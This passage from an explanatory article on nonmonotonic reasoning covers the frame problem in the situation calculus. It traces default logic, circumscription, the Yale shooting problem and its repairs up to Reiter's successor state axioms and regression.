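The theory has two extensions, and its meaning no longer depends on the order in which a program applies the defaults. Some theories have no extension. An example is a theory whose only default says that if it is consistent that the lamp is off, the reasoner believes that it is on. A proposed extension without this belief fails because the default adds it, and one with the belief fails because the default no longer applies and nothing else supports the belief.

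Someone who uses a theory with several extensions has to decide what to believe. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what is in all of them, and so has no opinion on Nixon's pacifism. If we add that Nixon is an adult and that adults are normally employed, both extensions contain the conclusion that he is employed, and the sceptic accepts it. A credulous reasoner picks one extension and accepts everything in it, since combining the extensions would mean believing that Nixon both is and is not a pacifist. Mott knew of no principled way to make this choice.

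The better policy depends on the task. Brewka and colleagues note that in diagnosis and planning, each extension may represent a different solution, in which case any one of them may be good enough. But when predicting the effects of an action, a robot that needs a red block should not assume that block A is red if it is red in one extension and blue in another.

Circumscription is sceptical by definition, since its conclusions must be true in all minimal models. McCarthy showed that if we rewrite the two rules about Nixon with Ab, we can conclude only that Nixon is an exception to at least one of them. This is no more than ordinary logic gives, but it avoids a contradiction.

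The logics also differ in which general statements about objects can be derived in them. McCarthy considered a default that a block is not on another unless somebody has stated that it is. From this default, one can conclude that each named block is not on A, but not that no block is on A. Circumscribing "on" gives the general statement, which a robot needs when planning to put something on A because it has to know that the top is clear.

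### Inertia in both logics

McCarthy made a first attempt to treat the frame problem this way in *The Frame Problem Considered as a Circumscription Problem* (1978), where he wanted to derive that blocks nobody has moved stay where they are. In terms of Ab, the law of inertia is

Holds(f,s) ∧ ¬Ab(f,a,s) → Holds(f,do(a,s))

If fluent f is true in situation s, it is still true after action a, unless a is an exception for f in s. This axiom applies to every fluent and every action. A second axiom, with ¬Holds in both places, covers the case where f is false. McCarthy's version for a world of blocks had one inertia axiom for location and another for colour.

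We can now return to the painted block. Block A is red and in the house in S0, and the robot moves it to the garden. Call the resulting situation s1. For each kind of action, we have an effect axiom and, following McCarthy, a sentence that cancels inertia for whatever the action changes:

- Holds(Position(x,p), do(Move(x,p),s))
- Ab(Position(x,q), Move(x,p), s)
- Holds(Colour(x,c), do(Paint(x,c),s))
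- Ab(Colour(x,d), Paint(x,c), s)

We also need axioms stating that nothing has two colours or two positions at once, that different names stand for different things, and that different sequences of actions lead to different situations. We minimise Ab and let Holds vary.

The cancelling sentences make moving a block an exception for its position, and painting a block an exception for its colour, in every model. No other exceptions are necessary, because the axioms are all true if each action changes only what its effect axiom mentions. So these are the only exceptions in every minimal model. Moving A is not an exception for its colour, so inertia gives Holds(Colour(A,Red),s1). The effect axiom implies that A is in the garden. Inertia does not apply to A's old position, and nothing is in two places at once, so A is no longer in the house.

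We needed no frame axiom about moving and colour. For the household robot, at most 200 cancelling sentences and two inertia axioms would replace the 10,000 frame axioms. The theory is also easier to extend. To account for a pot of blue paint, we add its effect and a sentence stating that moving an object into the pot is an exception for the object's colour, without editing any old axiom. The program then withdraws its conclusion that a block is still red after landing in the pot.

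Without the cancelling sentences, there could be a model in which moving A to the garden turns it blue. This model would have an extra exception at the move, but it would avoid one later, because painting A blue would no longer end its being red. Its set of exceptions would neither include nor be included in that of the model where A stays red until it is painted, so minimising Ab would not guarantee that A stays red after the move. Here we can prevent this by declaring every painting an exception for colour, whatever the situation. This remedy is harder to apply when an action's effect depends on what earlier actions have done, and the Yale shooting problem later showed that both logics can then give the wrong answer about a sequence of actions.

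In default logic, inertia is a rule that Reiter adapted from Sandewall and called the frame default. In the present notation, it is

Holds(f,s) : Holds(f,do(a,s)) / Holds(f,do(a,s))

A default rule can state that if a fact f is true in situation s, and it is consistent to assume that f is true after action a, then f is true after a. The rule Reiter published in 1978 had the consistency test but did not require f to be true in s, so a program could use it to conclude that a red block is now green.

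When the robot moves A to the garden, the frame default applies to both fluents that were true of A in S0. Nothing contradicts A still being red, so the reasoner concludes that it is red in s1. It cannot conclude that A is still in the house, because the effect axiom puts A in the garden and an object can have only one position at a time. The theory has only one extension, so sceptical and credulous reasoners agree. The default needs no cancelling sentences, because the effect axiom makes the consistency test fail. Logic programs later used the same rule successfully for sequences of actions.

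The frame default is weaker than the circumscribed axiom when knowledge is incomplete. Suppose the reasoner knows only that box B is at b or at c, and the robot then paints a table. The reasoner believes neither that B is at b nor that it is at c, so the default's prerequisite fails for both locations, and the reasoner can no longer conclude that B is at one of them. The circumscribed axiom allows reasoning by cases. In each case B stays where it was, so it is still at b or at c.

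### What the logics cost to compute

Classical first-order logic is undecidable, but it is semi-decidable, which means that a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the axioms. If a conclusion does not follow, the search may go on for ever. Brewka and colleagues report that first-order default logic is not even semi-decidable, because applying a default requires showing that something is *not* provable, and no algorithm can always do this. No program can therefore confirm every conclusion that follows from a default theory.

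Circumscription has a similar limit because its formula is second-order, and second-order logic has no complete proof procedure. McCarthy showed how much the formula can express by circumscribing "is a natural number" in two axioms, which state that 0 is a natural number and that the successor of a natural number is one too. The result is essentially mathematical induction, whose second-order form is not equivalent to any first-order formula.

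In other cases, the second-order formula reduces to a first-order one, and McCarthy called such circumscriptions collapsible. Lifschitz had proved that this happens for a certain class of universal axioms without functions. His result does not cover the situation calculus, because the function *do* keeps producing new situations. Some theories have no minimal models. For example, suppose the axioms require an endless sequence of exceptions but allow it to begin at any point. Removing the earliest exception always gives a smaller model, so no model is minimal, and the circumscription formula is contradictory.

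The problems become decidable when restricted to propositional logic, which has no variables or quantifiers, but they are still hard. A program can show that a conclusion does not follow classically by finding one model of the axioms in which it is false. For circumscription, that model must also be minimal, so the program has to check each candidate by searching for a smaller model. In the early 1990s, Georg Gottlob, partly with Thomas Eiter, proved that sceptical default reasoning and circumscription are both complete for the complexity class Π<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>. Computer scientists believe that this makes them strictly harder than ordinary propositional deduction.

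In practice, someone also had to supply the substitutions for circumscription. McCarthy used EKL, an interactive theorem prover, to check a proof about birds and ostriches. For the predicate describing what flies, he substituted the answer he wanted, that the fliers are the birds that are not ostriches, and called this "wishful thinking". In the cases he had looked at, finding a substitution was the same task as finding a model. He still thought circumscription had an advantage over default logic, whose consistency test takes place outside the logic. He knew of no program that could construct the models that test needed.

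Withdrawing conclusions also takes work. In an example from Reiter, a travel-planning program assumes that the traveller will start from Palo Alto and arranges a whole trip on that basis. If it then learns that the traveller will start from Los Angeles, it has to change the first leg, and perhaps the last, without discarding the rest. Reiter proposed storing each conclusion with the default assumptions it depends on, so that when an assumption fails, the program can delete only the conclusions that depend on it.

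## The Yale shooting problem and the repairs it prompted

Minimising exceptions gave the right answer about the painted block, where the robot performed a single action. In 1985 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University tried the method on a sequence of three actions, and it failed to give the obvious answer. McDermott had helped to invent one of the nonmonotonic logics.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, observed that hardly anyone had checked whether nonmonotonic logics gave the expected conclusions in practical problems. Logicians studied the technical details, while people who used default rules mostly hoped that the details would support them. The frame problem was a good test because researchers had long assumed that nonmonotonic logic would solve it, and because people have strong intuitions about which conclusions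 should follow. The paper won a best-paper award at that year's AAAI conference, and a revised version appeared in a journal as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

### Load, wait, shoot

In the example, somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person with it. Later papers often call the victim Fred, and in some versions he is a turkey. Hanks and McDermott used four axioms, which in the present notation are:

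1. Holds(Alive, S0)
2. ∀s Holds(Loaded, do(Load,s))
3. ∀s (Holds(Loaded,s) → Ab(Alive,Shoot,s) ∧ Holds(Dead,do(Shoot,s)))
4. ∀f ∀a ∀s (Holds(f,s) ∧ ¬Ab(f,a,s) → Holds(f,do(a,s)))

Fred is alive at the start, and loading the gun always makes it loaded. Under Axiom 3, shooting with a loaded gun kills Fred and is an exception to inertia for his being alive. Axiom 4 is the law of inertia. No axiom mentions waiting, because nothing of interest is supposed to happen then.

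The three actions produce three new situations:

S1 = do(Load, S0)

S2 = do(Wait, S1)

S3 = do(Shoot, S2)

In ordinary logic, we can conclude only that Fred is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1. To conclude more, we minimise Ab and let Holds vary, as we did with the painted block.

We get the model that everyone expects if we start at S0 and work forward in time, assuming at each step that nothing is an exception unless the axioms require it. Loading the gun does not affect Fred, so he is alive in S1. Waiting affects neither Fred nor the gun, so in S2 he is still alive and the gun is still loaded. Axiom 3 then makes the shot an exception, and Fred is dead in S3.

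We can also work backward from the end. Assume that the shot in S2 is not an exception for Alive. By axiom 3, shooting a loaded gun would be an exception, so the gun must be unloaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1, so by axiom 4 the wait must be an exception for Loaded. The gun becomes unloaded during the wait, and Fred survives.

| | Fred dies | The gun unloads |
|---|---|---|
| S1, after loading | Alive, loaded | Alive, loaded |
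| S2, after waiting | Alive, loaded | Alive, unloaded |
| S3, after shooting | Dead, loaded | Alive, unloaded |
| Exceptions in the sequence | Ab(Alive,Shoot,S2) | Ab(Loaded,Wait,S1) |

(In the model where Fred dies, the gun is still loaded at the end because no axiom states that shooting empties it.)

Both interpretations satisfy all four axioms. Every model has at least one exception in this sequence, because otherwise the gun would stay loaded until the shot, and axiom 3 would then make the shot an exception. Each of these two models has only one, so removing it would require adding another. The exception is Ab(Alive,Shoot,S2) in one model and Ab(Loaded,Wait,S1) in the other. The full models also contain exceptions outside this sequence, such as shooting immediately after loading, but each still has an exception that the other lacks, so both are minimal.

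Circumscription therefore lets us conclude that Fred is alive until the shot, but we cannot determine whether he is alive or dead in S3.

The wait is essential to the example. If somebody shoots immediately after loading, axiom 2 guarantees that the gun is loaded, so Fred dies in every model. After a wait, only inertia keeps the gun loaded, so a model can have an exception to inertia during the wait instead of at the shot.

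We could try the remedy that worked for painting and declare every shot an exception for Alive, just as we declared every painting an exception for colour. If every shot were an exception, whether or not the gun was loaded, unloading the gun during the wait would no longer avoid one. In every minimal model, the gun would then be loaded in S2 and Fred would be dead in S3. But we could no longer use inertia to conclude that Fred survives a shot from an empty gun. We would have to add a frame axiom for that case, and another for every action whose effect depends on a condition.

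### What Hanks and McDermott concluded

Default logic gives the same result. Hanks and McDermott kept the four axioms and replaced circumscription with a default that lets the reasoner assume ¬Ab(f,a,s) whenever this is consistent. The theory has two extensions, which correspond to the two minimal models. A sceptical reasoner cannot conclude whether Fred dies, and a credulous one may pick the extension in which the gun unloads. McDermott's nonmonotonic logic had the same two solutions, and replacing the situation calculus with another notation for time made no difference.

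Researchers already knew that conflicting defaults could produce several extensions, as in the example of Nixon, who is both a Quaker and a Republican. But here the conflict is between two uses of a single default. If we assume that waiting leaves the gun loaded, we can prove that the shot is an exception, and if we assume that the shot is not an exception, we can prove that the wait is. Reiter's frame default has the same difficulty once we add that dead people are not alive, because classical logic lets a reasoner apply the shooting axiom in reverse and infer from Fred's survival that the gun was unloaded.

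It is hard to see what else a logic could conclude about Nixon, but with Fred we have a clear reason to choose one of the models. We want to make assumptions in the order things happen, so that any exceptions come as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott saw no way to state this preference in the published versions of circumscription, which compare sets of exceptions only by inclusion, or in the rules of default logic. They concluded that the logics were inherently unable to represent this kind of reasoning.

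They also thought that adding the preference to a logic would achieve little. Circumscription had originally been attractive because one simple method would minimise predicates in the right way for every problem. If someone has to work out the right preference and then design a special circumscription axiom to produce it, the preference is the real theory. The axiom might still be useful if it led to unforeseen conclusions, but they thought such axioms usually ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory". Hanks had written a program that worked forward in time, calculating which facts persisted, and it correctly concluded that the victim died. In *A critique of pure reason* (1987), McDermott later went further and rejected the whole attempt to axiomatise common sense.

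McCarthy replied in January 1986 with *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*. He thought the example raised an important problem, but was surprised that Hanks and McDermott had drawn such general conclusions from so little evidence. He suggested that revised axioms might solve it, for example by treating causes as objects that sentences can be about. To show that logic could not handle common-sense reasoning, he argued, they would have to find a general property of that reasoning that no logic-based system had. This had happened once before, when researchers realised that common sense was nonmonotonic and that every existing logic was monotonic.

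McCarthy also argued that circumscription can be useful without a single minimal model, since it can leave open whether Nixon is a pacifist and still answer other questions about him. This defence does not help with Fred, because it is a mistake to leave open whether he survives the shooting. McCarthy admitted that he did not yet know whether to change circumscription, the axioms or both, and researchers tried all three.

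### Postponing changes

The earliest repairs built the order of time into the minimisation. Yoav Shoham designed a logic that minimises how much is known about each situation, starting with the earliest. He introduced the term "chronologically minimal" for the resulting models and proved that each theory in a restricted class has only one such model. Tın and Akman, in *Situated nonmonotonic temporal reasoning with BABY-SIT*, later used his theories to program the shooting example. Lifschitz proposed pointwise circumscription, which minimises a predicate one point at a time. In the shooting example, a point is a combination of a fluent, an action and a situation, and a formula gives earlier points priority.

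Kautz (1986), in *The Logic of Persistence*, worked out a simpler version in which times are whole numbers. He wrote Clip(t,f) if fluent f stops being true at time t. His law of inertia is

Hold(t,f) → (Hold(t+1,f) ⊕ Clip(t+1,f))

where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true. A fluent that is true at one time is either still true at the next or clipped there.

Kautz then defined model M as at least as good as model N if, for every clipping in M, either N has the same clipping or N has an earlier clipping that M lacks. This makes an early clipping worse than any number of later ones.

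In Kautz's version of the shooting, the victim is alive and the gun is loaded at time 1, and somebody fires the gun at time 3. Firing a loaded gun also empties it. If the gun stays loaded until the shot, there are two clippings at time 4, one for Alive and one for Loaded. If it mysteriously unloads at time 3, there is only one clipping, but it comes earlier. Kautz's preference favors the model without this earlier clipping, in which the victim dies, even though it has more clippings. Kautz wrote the preference as a second-order formula similar to McCarthy's and used it to prove that the victim is dead at time 4. This answered the technical challenge of expressing the preference in a form of circumscription, although it needed a new formula designed for reasoning about time.

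Kautz also gave an example that shows the problem with preferring later clippings. You leave your car in a parking lot in the morning, at time 1, and at time 1000 you look out of the window and find it gone. It must have disappeared at some time from 2 to 1000. Each of these possibilities has one clipping, and the best model is the one with the latest clipping. You therefore conclude that the car vanished just before you looked, although a thief could equally well have taken it five minutes after you parked.

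Ordinary minimisation does better here. None of the sets {Clip(2,Car)}, {Clip(3,Car)} and so on contains another, so all these models are minimal and we conclude only that the car disappeared at some point. This is the right conclusion for the car, although the same method wrongly leaves open whether Fred dies. Kautz thought that delaying changes often works because causes come before their effects, but that treating persistence properly would require a richer theory of causation.

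Chronological minimisation also has trouble when we know that a change will happen but have no upper limit on when. If the axioms state only that the car will be gone at some time, every model can be improved by moving the car's disappearance later, so there is no minimal model. The circumscription formula is then contradictory, as it is for other theories without minimal models. Kautz avoided this by naming the unknown time, because his method compares two models only if the name refers to the same time in both.

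Another example involves reasoning from an effect to its cause. Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, called it the murder mystery and credited Kautz with a similar one. Fred is alive at first, and we don't know whether the gun is loaded. Somebody shoots and then waits, and after the wait Fred is dead. We would conclude that the gun was loaded and the shot killed him. But chronological minimisation delays his death until the wait, so it concludes that the gun was unloaded and that Fred survived the shot, then died during the wait for no reason.

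Putting changes as early as possible would not solve the murder mystery. Fred would then die at the moment of the shot, but this would not imply that the gun was loaded. The axioms imply that a loaded gun kills Fred, but they don't rule out his dying when an empty gun is fired. Both possibilities involve the same exception, Ab(Alive,Shoot,S0), so minimising exceptions cannot favour one over the other. Baker and Ginsberg also doubted that practical problems would divide neatly into predicting the future and explaining the past.

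### Minimising causes

McCarthy had suggested changing the axioms to mention causes. Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, did this using only simple forms of circumscription, and applied the method to the shooting and to blocks that a robot can move and paint. In an approach of this kind, Causes(a,f,v) means that action a causes fluent f to take the value v. The facts for the shooting are

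Causes(Load, Loaded, True)

Causes(Shoot, Alive, False)

with the condition that shooting works only if the gun is loaded. Another axiom states that a fluent changes only if the action causes it to change. We then minimise Causes instead of exceptions to inertia.

The gun can become unloaded during the wait only if Causes(Wait,Loaded,False) also holds. Adding this fact does not remove Causes(Shoot,Alive,False), which is an axiom, so the model in which the gun unloads has all the causal facts of the expected model and one more, and is not minimal. The earlier problem arose because one abnormality could be exchanged for another. Ab(Alive,Shoot,S2) described one shot in one situation, and that exception disappeared if the gun was empty. Causes(Shoot,Alive,False) has no situation argument and remains true whether or not the gun is loaded.

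This also solves the murder mystery. Fred can die during the wait only if waiting causes death, and the shot can kill him only if the gun is loaded. Assuming that the gun was loaded is therefore the only way to explain his death without a new causal fact.

In *Simple Causal Minimizations for Temporal Persistence and Projection*, Haugh (1987) tried minimising two kinds of cause without relying on any special minimisation technique. Minimising potential causes was useful for predicting the outcome of actions, but it produced a notion of persistence considerably different from the ordinary one. Minimising what he called determined causes gave the results that people expect. He also identified classes of scenarios that this method handles correctly and chronological minimisation does not.

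Baker and Ginsberg found a difficulty when some effects follow from others. Suppose we add a fluent Dead and a state constraint, a formula that must be true in every possible state of the world:

Holds(Dead,s) ↔ ¬Holds(Alive,s)

We want to conclude that because shooting causes Fred to stop being alive, it also causes him to be dead. The axioms do not include Causes(Shoot,Dead,True), so it has to follow from the minimisation. But there is another minimal model in which it does not hold.

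In this model, Fred is alive and the gun is unloaded at the start, and *loading* the gun kills him. Fred is already dead by the time the gun is loaded, so shooting never has to change Dead from false to true. The model contains extra causal facts about loading but lacks Causes(Shoot,Dead,True), so its set of causal facts neither contains nor is contained in the expected model's set. Minimising Causes therefore does not rule it out.

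Writing Causes(Shoot,Dead,True) as an axiom would remove the difficulty in this example. But a general theory would then need an axiom for every indirect effect of every action, and having to list those effects is the ramification problem. Baker and Ginsberg considered none of the suggestions made up to then completely satisfactory. Hanks and McDermott objected to causal axioms for a different reason. They thought nonmonotonic logic was meant to let people write intuitive rules such as the law of inertia, and they did not find the new descriptions of causality intuitive.

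### Baker's method

In 1989 Andrew Baker proposed a method that kept the law of inertia and still compared models by set inclusion, as ordinary circumscription does. The original attempt let *Holds* vary during the minimisation, so whether the gun was loaded in S2 could differ between models. Baker (1991), in *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus*, instead fixed *Holds* across the models he compared and let the function *do* vary.

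We can picture situations as points, each with a fixed label stating which fluents are true there. For each action, an arrow leads from a point to the resulting situation. Baker's minimisation keeps the labels fixed and varies where the arrows lead. If an arrow leads to a point where a fluent has a different value, that fluent is an exception for the action at the starting point. The minimisation selects the arrangements of arrows whose sets of exceptions are minimal under set inclusion.

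The method also needs an axiom that every consistent combination of fluents is true in some situation. Alive and Loaded have four combinations, so there is a situation in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, even if no sequence of actions leads to it. Shooting in that situation kills Fred, so it is an exception for Alive in every model.

In the model where the wait unloads the gun, the arrow for waiting leads from S1 to a situation in which the gun is unloaded, which is an exception for Loaded. We can remove this exception by redrawing the arrow so that it leads to a situation where Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. The next shot now kills Fred, but this adds no new exception, because shooting in that situation was already an exception. The model in which the gun unloads therefore has an unnecessary exception and is not minimal. Without the axiom about combinations, there might be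 no suitable situation for the arrow to lead to.

In a version for readers who preferred to leave do alone, Baker and Ginsberg put the same idea in terms of states. A state is a list of the values of the fluents, such as [alive, loaded], and it does not include the actions that led there. They attached exceptions to states and minimised those. One advantage was that they could keep the assumption that different names refer to different things, which conflicts with letting do vary. For the shooting, the theory has to contain

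Ab(Alive, Shoot, [alive, loaded])

The set of exceptions does not have to contain Ab(Loaded,Wait,[alive,loaded]), and adding that exception would not remove the one for shooting. So the gun stays loaded during the wait and Fred dies. In the murder mystery, if the gun was unloaded at the start, Fred's death requires a new exception in the state [alive, unloaded] or in a later one. If the gun was loaded, the exception for shooting that the axioms already require is enough.

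The constraint linking Dead to Alive also causes no trouble. Even if loading were fatal, the state in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded would still exist, and shooting in that state must change both Dead and Alive. Baker and Ginsberg also tested their method on a world with three blocks, where each place can hold only one block. If the robot moves a block, the constraint that a block has only one location implies that the block has left its old place, so no separate axiom is needed.

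In the blocks world, some combinations of fluents are impossible, such as two blocks in the same place. An axiom requiring a situation for every combination would contradict the constraints. Baker and Ginsberg therefore required a situation only for states that are not inconsistent, and minimised the predicate "inconsistent" before anything else, so that a state counts as inconsistent only if the constraints rule it out. Their method requires a list of enough fluents to describe each state completely, which they acknowledged was fairly restrictive. Baker's general axiom about the existence of situations is more complicated, because it circumscribes a second-order predicate and becomes a third-order formula.

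G. Neelakantan Kartha published counterexamples to Baker's approach in 1994. Kartha's 1996 paper, *On the Range of Applicability of Baker's Approach to the Frame Problem*, showed that the approach gives the expected results when used to predict the outcome of actions in deterministic domains, where an action performed in a given state can have only one result.

Minimising exceptions can give wrong answers when an action is nondeterministic, as with a coin toss. The effect axiom for the toss allows the coin to land on either heads or tails. If the coin shows heads before the toss, landing on heads requires no exception, while landing on tails requires an exception for the fluent Heads. Minimising exceptions therefore implies that tossing a coin never turns it over. Chronological minimisation gives the same wrong answer because it also avoids the change from one side to the other. The theory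 needs to include the fact that a toss may change which side shows, even if a particular toss doesn't.

### Proving when a method is correct

Baker and Ginsberg remarked that most of the proposed solutions had turned out to be flawed, and that most of the analysis had taken place "over coffee tables". One researcher would propose a method that worked for the shooting problem, and another would find an example it got wrong. Erik Sandewall, whose "Unless" rules had been an early attempt at default reasoning, collected about a dozen such examples into a test suite. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, used the suite to test an approach in ordinary monotonic logic, although passing the suite does not guarantee that a method will work on other examples.

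In his 1994 book *Features and Fluents*, Sandewall proposed proving which classes of scenarios a method handles correctly. *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* defines a scenario description as partial information about the initial and other states, together with descriptions of some of the actions and when they happened. The shooting and the murder mystery are both examples. Sandewall first defined which histories of the world were possible for a scenario, without reference to any particular nonmonotonic logic. A method is correct for a class of scenarios if it selects exactly the possible histories for every scenario in the class.

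This approach led to a disagreement about where inertia belongs. Sandewall thought it had to be part of the ontology, the account of what the world is like. In the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change (1997), a correspondent found this an odd use of "ontology" but agreed that Sandewall had an important point. The classical approach in AI was to look for axioms that seemed intuitively correct. If the possible histories are defined separately, one can prove that the axioms are correct relative to that definition, although someone still has to judge whether the definition fits the world.

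PMON is one method that passed such an assessment. Doherty (1996) reports in *PMON+* that it is correct for a class of problems called K-IA. In this class, we know accurately which actions take place, and fluents change only because of those actions. An action may have several possible results, and observations may concern later times as well as the start.

PMON uses a predicate that Sandewall called occlusion. A fluent is occluded while an action allows it to change, whether or not it does change. Loading occludes Loaded, shooting a loaded gun occludes Alive, and waiting occludes nothing. The method works in three steps:

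1. Take each history in which the actions have their stated effects, and keep its facts fixed.
2. Within that history, minimise occlusion, so that a fluent is occluded only where one of the actions makes it so.
3. Discard the history if a fluent changes while it is not occluded, or if it contradicts an observation.

PMON rules out the history in which the gun unloads during the wait, because waiting does not occlude Loaded. Fewer fluents are occluded in that history, since shooting an empty gun does not occlude Alive, but this does not matter because PMON minimises occlusion within each history separately and does not compare the amounts across histories.

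In the murder mystery, Fred cannot die during the wait, and the shot can kill him only if the gun is loaded, so the gun must have been loaded from the start. Tossing a coin occludes Heads, so the coin may land either way. PMON also needs less powerful logic than its definition suggests, because its circumscription formula reduces to a first-order one.

The proof covers only scenarios in the class. In the stolen car example, no action in the description allows the car to move, so every history in which it disappears is discarded, and none that remain fit the observation. We would have to add the possibility of theft to the description. The constraint linking Dead to Alive causes a similar contradiction if shooting occludes only Alive, because Dead must then change without being occluded. Doherty's report describes extensions of PMON, and later work on occlusion also addressed indirect effects.

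The table compares these methods with the original attempt to minimise Ab.

| Method | What it minimises | Succeeds on | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary circumscription | Exceptions to inertia, with Holds varying | Painted block | Yale shooting |
| Chronological minimisation | Changes, with earlier ones counting most | Yale shooting | Stolen car, murder mystery |
| Causal minimisation | Facts about what each action causes | Yale shooting, murder mystery | Shooting with the constraint linking Dead and Alive |
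| Baker's method | Exceptions to inertia, with Holds fixed and do varying | Yale shooting, including the constraint | Coin toss |
| PMON | Occlusion within each history | All scenarios in the class K-IA | Stolen car with no theft described, unlisted indirect effects |

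## Solving the frame problem in ordinary logic

The repairs to the Yale shooting problem described so far all choose among the models that the axioms allow. In the late 1980s, some researchers instead wrote extra axioms that rule out the unwanted models, so that the right conclusions follow by ordinary monotonic deduction. To keep the number of axioms small, they organised them by fluent. Each axiom lists the only actions that can change a given fluent.

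### Explanation closure

Andrew Haas proposed axioms of this kind in 1987. Imagine a robot that is holding box B while it walks from L0 to L1. We want to prove that it is still holding the box when it arrives. Instead of a frame axiom for every action that leaves the robot's grip alone, Haas's approach needs a single axiom:

Holding(x,s) ∧ ¬Holding(x,do(a,s)) → a = PutDown(x) ∨ a = Drop(x)

Holding(x,s) is short for Holds(Holding(x),s). If the robot was holding x before action a and is not holding it afterwards, then a was either putting x down or dropping it. If the robot were no longer holding box B after the walk, Walk(L0,L1) would have to be the same action as PutDown(B) or Drop(B). Walking is neither of these, so the robot is still holding the box.

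We also have to state that walking is neither of these, because two names in first-order logic can refer to the same thing. Unique-names axioms for actions do this:

- Walk(x,y) ≠ Drop(z), and similarly for every other pair of action names
- Drop(x) = Drop(y) → x = y, and similarly for every other action

Without the axiom about Drop(x) and Drop(y), we could not prove that a robot with a box in one hand and a cup in the other still has the box after dropping the cup.

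Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, named these "explanation closure axioms" because each gives a complete set of explanations for one type of change. He thought they were worth writing down even without the frame problem. People who see wet grass think almost at once of rain, a sprinkler, dew or melted snow, and a machine would need similar knowledge to understand stories.

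For the household robot with 50 actions and 200 fluents, we need two closure axioms per fluent, one for becoming true and one for becoming false, or 400 axioms instead of 10,000. They are also short on average, because together they mention only 200 effects. Schubert claimed that closure axioms generally take up about as much space as the effect axioms. He admitted that this was an intuitive claim about "natural" theories and that he probably could not make it precise.

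Closure axioms also work when several things happen at once. A frame axiom stating that walking leaves the robot's grip unchanged is false if the robot can walk and drop the box at the same time. In one of Schubert's examples, a robot picks up a box with a ginger cat inside and carries it across a room while a man walks somewhere else. A closure axiom states that the cat can change colour only if somebody paints or dyes it. The plan consists only of two walks and a pick-up, so the cat is still ginger at the end.

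Schubert's other argument was that default methods assume too much. Suppose the robot drops a cup. Fragile objects break when the robot drops them, but we don't know whether the cup is fragile. If we minimise abnormality, we conclude that the cup did not break and therefore was not fragile, although nothing we know supports this. A closure axiom stating that objects break only if the robot drops them leaves both questions open. It also lets us reason backwards, so if the cup broke during an unknown action, we can conclude that the robot dropped it.

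### Successor state axioms

In *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (1991), Reiter combined the effect axioms and closure axioms for a fluent into one successor state axiom, which specifies exactly when the fluent is true after any action. He built on work by Haas, by Schubert, and by Edwin Pednault, who had shown how to generate frame axioms systematically from effect axioms. Schubert later called Reiter's method an "elegant and useful extension" of explanation closure in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*.

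We can derive these axioms for the Yale shooting, using Kautz's version, in which firing the gun also empties it. To keep the example short, we assume that every action is always possible. There are three effect axioms:

- Loaded(do(Load,s))
- ¬Loaded(do(Shoot,s))
- Loaded(s) → ¬Alive(do(Shoot,s))

We first rewrite them so that the action is a variable. Loaded(do(Load,s)) becomes

a = Load → Loaded(do(a,s))

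If another action also loaded the gun, we could add it to the left-hand side with "or". In this way, we can collect everything that makes a fluent F true into one formula, γ+(a,s), and everything that makes it false into another, γ−(a,s). (γ is the Greek letter gamma.) The effect axioms for F then reduce to two:

γ+(a,s) → F(do(a,s))

γ−(a,s) → ¬F(do(a,s))

For the shooting, the formulas are as follows.

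| Fluent | γ+, what makes it true | γ−, what makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded | a = Load | a = Shoot |
| Alive | Nothing | a = Shoot ∧ Loaded(s) |

Next we make the completeness assumption, that γ+ and γ− include every way in which F can change. This gives two closure axioms:

¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a,s)) → γ+(a,s)

F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a,s)) → γ−(a,s)

As long as γ+ and γ− are never true together, these four axioms are equivalent to one:

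F(do(a,s)) ↔ γ+(a,s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ−(a,s))

A fluent is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

To see why this follows, suppose F is true after action a. If F was false before, the closure axiom for becoming true implies γ+. If F was true before, γ− must be false, or the effect axiom would make F false. Conversely, if γ+ is true, the effect axiom makes F true. If F was true and γ− is false, F stays true because the closure axiom allows it to become false only when γ− is true.

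If neither γ+ nor γ− is true, the axiom reduces to F(do(a,s)) ↔ F(s), so F keeps its value. The axiom therefore replaces all the frame axioms for F, although it contains only the conditions under which F changes.

### Fred dies

Putting the formulas from the table into the general axiom gives

Loaded(do(a,s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ Shoot)

Alive(do(a,s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = Shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

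We add that Fred is alive in S0 and that Load, Wait and Shoot are three different actions. As before, S1, S2 and S3 are the situations after loading, waiting and shooting.

1. The gun is loaded in S1 because the action was Load. Fred is alive in S1 because he was alive in S0 and Load is not Shoot.
2. The gun is still loaded in S2 because it was loaded in S1 and Wait is not Shoot. Fred is still alive for the same reason.
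3. The next action is Shoot and the gun is loaded in S2, so Alive(S3) is false.

The axioms now rule out the model in which the gun unloads during the wait, so we don't need a preference among models to exclude it. Step 2 depends on the unique-names axioms, because without them Wait and Shoot could name the same action, and waiting could then fire the gun.

The same axioms solve the murder mystery, in which Fred is alive in S0, somebody shoots and then waits, and Fred is dead afterwards. Waiting cannot make Alive false, so Fred was already dead after the shot. The shot therefore killed him, and by the axiom for Alive this is possible only if the gun was loaded.

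The household robot example has 200 successor state axioms, one for each fluent. Reiter's theories also have an axiom for each of the 50 actions, giving the conditions under which it is possible. These 250 axioms replace the 200 effect axioms and 10,000 frame axioms. Stating separately that each pair of actions is different would add 1,225 more, but these statements all have the same pattern, so a program can generate them without knowledge of the domain. According to *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus* (2020), researchers typically describe actions with some variation of Reiter's theories.

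### Regression

A successor state axiom has *do* on the left-hand side but not on the right, so we can use it to replace a question about the situation after an action with one about the situation before it. Repeating this until only S0 remains is called regression.

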